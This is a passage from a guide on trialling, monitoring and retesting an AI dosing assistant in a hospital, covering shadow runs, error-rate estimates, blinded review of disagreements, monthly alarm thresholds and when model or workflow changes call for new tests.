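Before anyone acts on its answers, the assistant should run alongside the existing process. Pharmacists continue to calculate doses as usual while the assistant answers the same requests, and the hospital stores the assistant's figures where the pharmacists can't see them. In eight weeks it would answer about 11,200 requests.

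If the tests led the hospital to expect an error rate of 0.05%, the trial should produce about 6 wrong figures. If it produces 20, the test questions were probably easier than the real ones, and the hospital should find out how before going further.

When the pharmacist and the assistant disagree, either could be wrong. If pharmacists make errors in 0.3% of calculations, as in the earlier example, about 34 of the disagreements will come from their mistakes. The person who settles each case should not know which figure came from the assistant. Someone should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may have used the same wrong weight. Even if 300 such cases contain no errors, up to 1% of the rest could be wrong, or about 110 figures.

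People may behave differently once they rely on the answers, so the next stage could be a trial on one ward for a few months, with every check in place. During the trial, the hospital would measure how often staff question the assistant's figures.

### Monitoring and retesting

After release, the hospital can also use the automatic recalculation to monitor the assistant. If the assistant normally disagrees with the software on 0.1% of figures, a month of 6,000 calculations will produce about 6 disagreements. Chance alone would produce 13 or more in fewer than 1 month in 100, so the hospital could investigate any month with that many. For adverse events, a nurse can read a random sample of notes each month, including some that the assistant didn't flag.

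Past errors are a good source of new checks. Dar describes a system that searches the logs of AI agents for mistakes that developers have already seen. Before running a check, the system confirms that the check detects known examples of the mistake. If no logs fit the check's conditions, the system records the check as skipped, so nobody mistakes an empty search for a pass.

Dar's logs also showed a search tool wrongly returning no results for some valid searches. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty. On a ward, a similar fault could make the recorded number of falls drop suddenly, so the hospital should investigate a sudden drop as carefully as a sudden rise.

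Some changes require new tests before use continues:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or reasoning setting | Every job that uses it, with fresh items |
| New data format or unit in the record system | Finding the inputs, then the whole job |
| New clinic, ward or type of patient | The mix of requests, and any group not yet tested |
| New formula or dosing threshold | The requirement, the answer key and the calculator |
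| New staff, or much more work for each pharmacist | The catch rate of the human check |
| An alarm from monitoring | The affected group, which goes back to manual work until it passes |

Retesting takes less work when the calculator is separate from the language model. If the provider replaces the language model, the hospital has to test again whether the assistant finds the right values, but it doesn't have to retest the calculator, which passed on all 215 million inputs and hasn't changed.
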